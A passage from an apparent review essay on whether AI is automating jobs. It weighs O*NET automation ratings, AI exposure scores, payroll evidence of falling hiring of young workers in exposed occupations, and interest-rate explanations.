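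The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar case based on how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution but expect it to reach the economy by the usual route, from invention to useful products to changes in how organizations work. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul (*What will be left for us to work on?*), Narayanan (2026) defended this view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that prospect seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

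The exception covers much of the dispute, since many people who expect sudden change expect it to come from AI improving itself. Narayanan has to rely on slow adoption to answer them. That argument is stronger than the one from missing precursors, because it would apply even to a technology invented tomorrow. But it assumes that people and organizations will keep limiting the pace of change, which becomes less certain as AI does more of the work of adapting products and reorganizing firms.

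### The abrupt change Hanson does expect

In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson does expect the world economy to go through a rapid transition some time in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy would double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson argues that a factory can already produce as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but factories can't make workers. Once they can make human-level AIs, they can make everything they need to double. But he rejects "foom", in which one small project suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

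This forecast weakens the argument from missing precursors. If the transition takes only a decade, it could begin in 2030 with no sign of it in data that end in 2019. Hanson therefore needs other reasons for placing it much later, mainly AI's small share of pay and the history of false alarms.

Hanson also has a plan in case he is wrong about the timing. In his Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he writes that it is "not crazy" to think machines could displace most workers fairly suddenly and without much warning. He would define the event, for example as labor force participation falling from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, by a set date. A fund would split a broad portfolio of stocks, bonds and property into two assets, one paying out only if the event happens and the other only if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first as insurance, and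 investors who think the event unlikely would buy the second for a higher return.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent annual risk would cost about $300 a year, but that policy would pay only one year's wages. Insuring twenty years' wages would cost about $6,000 a year, unless the portfolio soared in value after the event, as it might in an economy that doubles every few months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insurance can't protect people from what mass unemployment might do to society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people were insured. Trading in the two assets would also produce a running forecast, because the price of the workers' asset divided by the price of the whole portfolio would show how likely traders thought it was that most jobs would suddenly disappear.

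## Has the evidence since 2022 changed the picture?

The only known update to Scholl and Hanson's study is the five-year extension that Hanson mentioned in his May 2025 note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*. Neither seems to have published figures for it, so nobody else can check which tests Scholl repeated or how small the differences were.

The update is weak evidence about generative AI because O*NET renews its automation ratings slowly. Release 26.0 in 2021 brought new answers to the questionnaire with the automation item for 100 occupations, and release 29.0 in 2024 did so for 80. Only two of these yearly rounds came out between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and Hanson's note, so roughly 700 of the 900 ratings must have been older than ChatGPT.

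Suppose that 180 of 900 occupations had ratings from after the launch, that AI had affected a third of those 180, and that workers in the affected occupations now scored their jobs half a point higher. The average for all occupations would rise by 0.2 × ⅓ × 0.5, or about 0.03 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and Scholl could fairly have called it not much of a change.

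The updates have since sped up. The August 2026 release renewed these ratings for 177 of 912 occupations, compared with 78 in the previous year's release, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). But the three releases from 2024 to 2026 cover at most 335 occupations, just over a third. Comparisons with older data are also getting harder. In December 2025, O*NET replaced its work styles ratings for 891 occupations using a method that combines AI with expert judgement. It also plans to expand from 57 to 81 the number of elements in the part of the database that contains the automation item.

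### How much has AI automated?

Workers still report little automation in their jobs. In Singulariki's tabulation, which predates the August 2026 release, only 47 of 894 occupations score 3 ("moderately automated") or higher. Travel agents come first at 3.80, followed by postal mail sorters and chemical plant operators, and air traffic controllers and airline pilots also rank near the top. These jobs use booking systems, sorting machines and autopilots, most of which existed long before ChatGPT. The top 25 include no programmers, writers or customer service representatives. But a single release can't show a trend, and many of the ratings in this one are too old to reflect recent changes.

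Surveys of AI use show much faster change. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) reported in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, that about 9 percent of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services, up from 5 percent a year and a half earlier. The Census Bureau's figure is now about 20 percent, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Part of that rise is due to a new survey question, which since November 2025 has asked about any use of AI in the firm. A national household survey finds that over 40 percent of employed people use AI at work. This is higher than the share of firms partly because large employers are more likely to have adopted AI.

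Using AI is different from automating a job. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a clause still does the lawyer's work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite a survey in which about 27 percent of AI-using firms had used it to replace tasks that workers did. If that share also holds for the 20 percent of firms that use AI now, about one firm in twenty has replaced some tasks, though the survey doesn't measure how many tasks each firm replaced. In the Census data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI changed their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

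O*NET's question may not be able to detect this kind of automation. A programmer whose AI writes most of her code could answer "highly automated" because of the code, or "slightly" because she spends all day giving instructions and checking results. If many people like her answer "slightly", automation could rise a great deal without raising the scores, much as drifting standards could have hidden earlier increases.

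### Has AI reached different jobs?

Scholl and Hanson thought most of their 25 predictors made sense "in terms of traditional mechanical styles of job automation", as *Automation* quotes them. Creative thinking, innovation and mathematics were all associated with less automation. Generative AI doesn't depend on conveyor belts or workers repeating the same motion, so it could change that pattern.

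AI exposure scores suggest that it can. A common one, by Eloundou and colleagues, sorts the tasks O*NET lists for each occupation by whether a large language model could halve the time they take:

exposure = (A + 0.5 × B) / number of tasks

A is the number of tasks that the model could speed up this much by itself, and B is the number for which it would need extra software or an image generator. An occupation with 20 tasks scores 0.5 if A is 6 and B is 8.

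Anthropic has a measure that also takes account of what people use its AI model, Claude, for. Collab365's *AI slows entry-level hiring in jobs most exposed to automation* reports scores on this measure of 75 percent for computer programmers, 70 percent for customer service representatives and 67 percent for data entry keyers. Data entry is the sort of repetitive work that Scholl and Hanson's predictors link to automation, whereas programming draws on abilities that used to protect a job from it. AI therefore seems to have added new kinds of work to those already open to automation. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, likewise conclude that recent AI and robotics have narrowed the bottlenecks on which Frey and Osborne based their scores.

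AI's reach is still uneven. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that by Anthropic's measure, 40 percent of workers are in jobs with no measured exposure and fewer than 10 percent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

None of this repeats Scholl and Hanson's test, because exposure scores describe what AI could do or what people ask it to do. The scores also rely heavily on O*NET's job descriptions. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, found that 16 of the 19 main studies they reviewed used O*NET data. Matching AI conversations to those descriptions can give odd results. In Anthropic's usage data from May 2026, the top occupation is document management specialist, with 5.1 percent of use. That probably reflects how broadly O*NET words the job's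 tasks more than how many document managers use Claude.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 25-feature model on recent data. The range of work AI can do has clearly changed, but we don't know whether creative thinking and mathematics still predict low reported automation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people each month. They sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and track employment by age. Brynjolfsson also co-created the "Suitability for Machine Learning" score.

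Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and hardly at all because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay barely responded. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

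Scholl and Hanson's method would probably have missed this, because they compared whole occupations. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. A difference of two percentage points over three and a half years would be hard to notice among the ordinary employment changes in 832 occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for education. If graduates fared badly for reasons other than AI, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement,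 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modeling choices.

### Interest rates or AI?

Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in job postings for occupations exposed to AI to higher interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their evidence is easy to check against other work. They examined 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with less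 than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had also happened by June 2023, which seems too early for AI to have caused it. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software in March of that year, and released the corporate version of ChatGPT in August. Few firms could have reorganized their work that quickly.

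Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring slowdown would reduce employment most among the youngest workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by a quarter. The 25-year-olds leave the group when they turn 26, and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds who turn 23. This happens even though no employer has treated young workers differently. In the actual job postings, junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel.

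Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The aging example weakens this reply, because a single drop in hiring in 2022 could keep the gap growing until 2026. If everyone enters the occupation at 22 and hiring drops permanently by a fifth, then each year a full-sized cohort ages out of the 22-to-25 group and one four-fifths as large enters. Employment in that group therefore falls by 5 percent of its original level every year for four years.

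The New York Fed's results fit this account fairly well. Its economists used Anthropic's measure of AI exposure to compare job postings in more and less exposed occupations each quarter. The gap began to open before ChatGPT came out and stopped growing after 2023. They also found no clear difference between junior and senior postings. A Swedish study described in ProMarket used the seven months between the central bank's first rate rise and ChatGPT's launch to separate the effects of the two, and found little evidence that ChatGPT had one.

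Interest rates don't fully explain the slowdown, though. Hiring would have had to stay low for years after rates peaked, and rates don't obviously explain why the declines were mainly in occupations where AI does tasks for people. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, when the models were much better and more firms had them. Higher rates and overhiring during the pandemic probably started the slowdown, and AI may well have added to it since 2024. If the aging effect is the main reason the gap is still growing, the gap should level off by about 2027 unless hiring falls again.

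### Unemployment, earnings and the mix of jobs

Evidence on the whole workforce is more reassuring. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labor force or move to less exposed occupations. The results were similar with five measures of exposure, though two, both of which used language models to rate tasks, showed a small relative rise in unemployment of 0.2 to 0.3 points for exposed workers.

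The difference in favor of exposed workers has since shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. SIEPR extended the same comparison into 2026 and found increases of 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed, so exposed workers have still not done worse.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect a lack of entry-level hiring. The survey behind these figures classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation. This helps reconcile Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result with the ADP data. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* similarly reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022 but some signs of slower hiring of young people.

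In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI. They linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay, then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't. The paper's current abstract rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including for early-career jobs and the heaviest users.

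Those two years came before AI agents could do long projects, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. Comparing adopters with others could also miss a fall in hiring that affects both. But the Danish study is the best evidence that AI can change work without changing pay. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a newer version of the study, employers have mostly responded by reorganizing tasks and adding new ones, such as overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

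If AI were eliminating some occupations and expanding others, the mix of jobs should be changing faster than usual. A standard measure of this adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers and nurses rise from 5 to 7, the mix has changed by 2 percent. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found mostly stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

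Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the evidence, puts the recent pace of change close to that of the years after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then the internet spread commercially. Change was faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but that period includes the pandemic, and the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s saw larger shifts. The review also cites Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), who found that who gets the new jobs can change a lot even when the overall pace is slow. In the 1990s and 2000s, low-skill and high-skill jobs both grew faster than those in the middle. In 2016–2022, high-skill jobs, which are the most exposed to AI, outgrew both other groups.

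### Why capability and employment can diverge

Programming is the clearest example of AI's abilities improving without a matching change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and by mid-2026 AI was completing half of METR's twelve-hour projects. Yet SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, although more slowly than before. Over the past year, job postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations.

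One reason is that cheaper software increases demand for it. Suppose AI multiplies each programmer's output by k and the price of software falls in proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy kᵉ times as much software, and the number of programmers changes by a factor of

kᵉ / k = kᵉ⁻¹

If output per programmer doubles and e is 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent. If e is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent, and if e is 1, it stays the same. So the same improvement in AI can create or destroy programming jobs, and we can't infer from employment alone how much of the work AI has taken over.

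SIEPR also cites a study in which employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. This fits the idea that AI lets firms expand, but growing firms may be more likely to buy AI.

Even a very large saving of labor can be invisible in occupational data at first. Suppose a firm has one programmer direct a group of AI agents for two weeks on a project that would once have taken ten people a year. If the firm would never have paid for the larger project, nobody loses a job. If it would have hired ten people, the loss is ten openings that it never posts. The programmer stays on the payroll under the same job title, and it may be years before O*NET next surveys her occupation.
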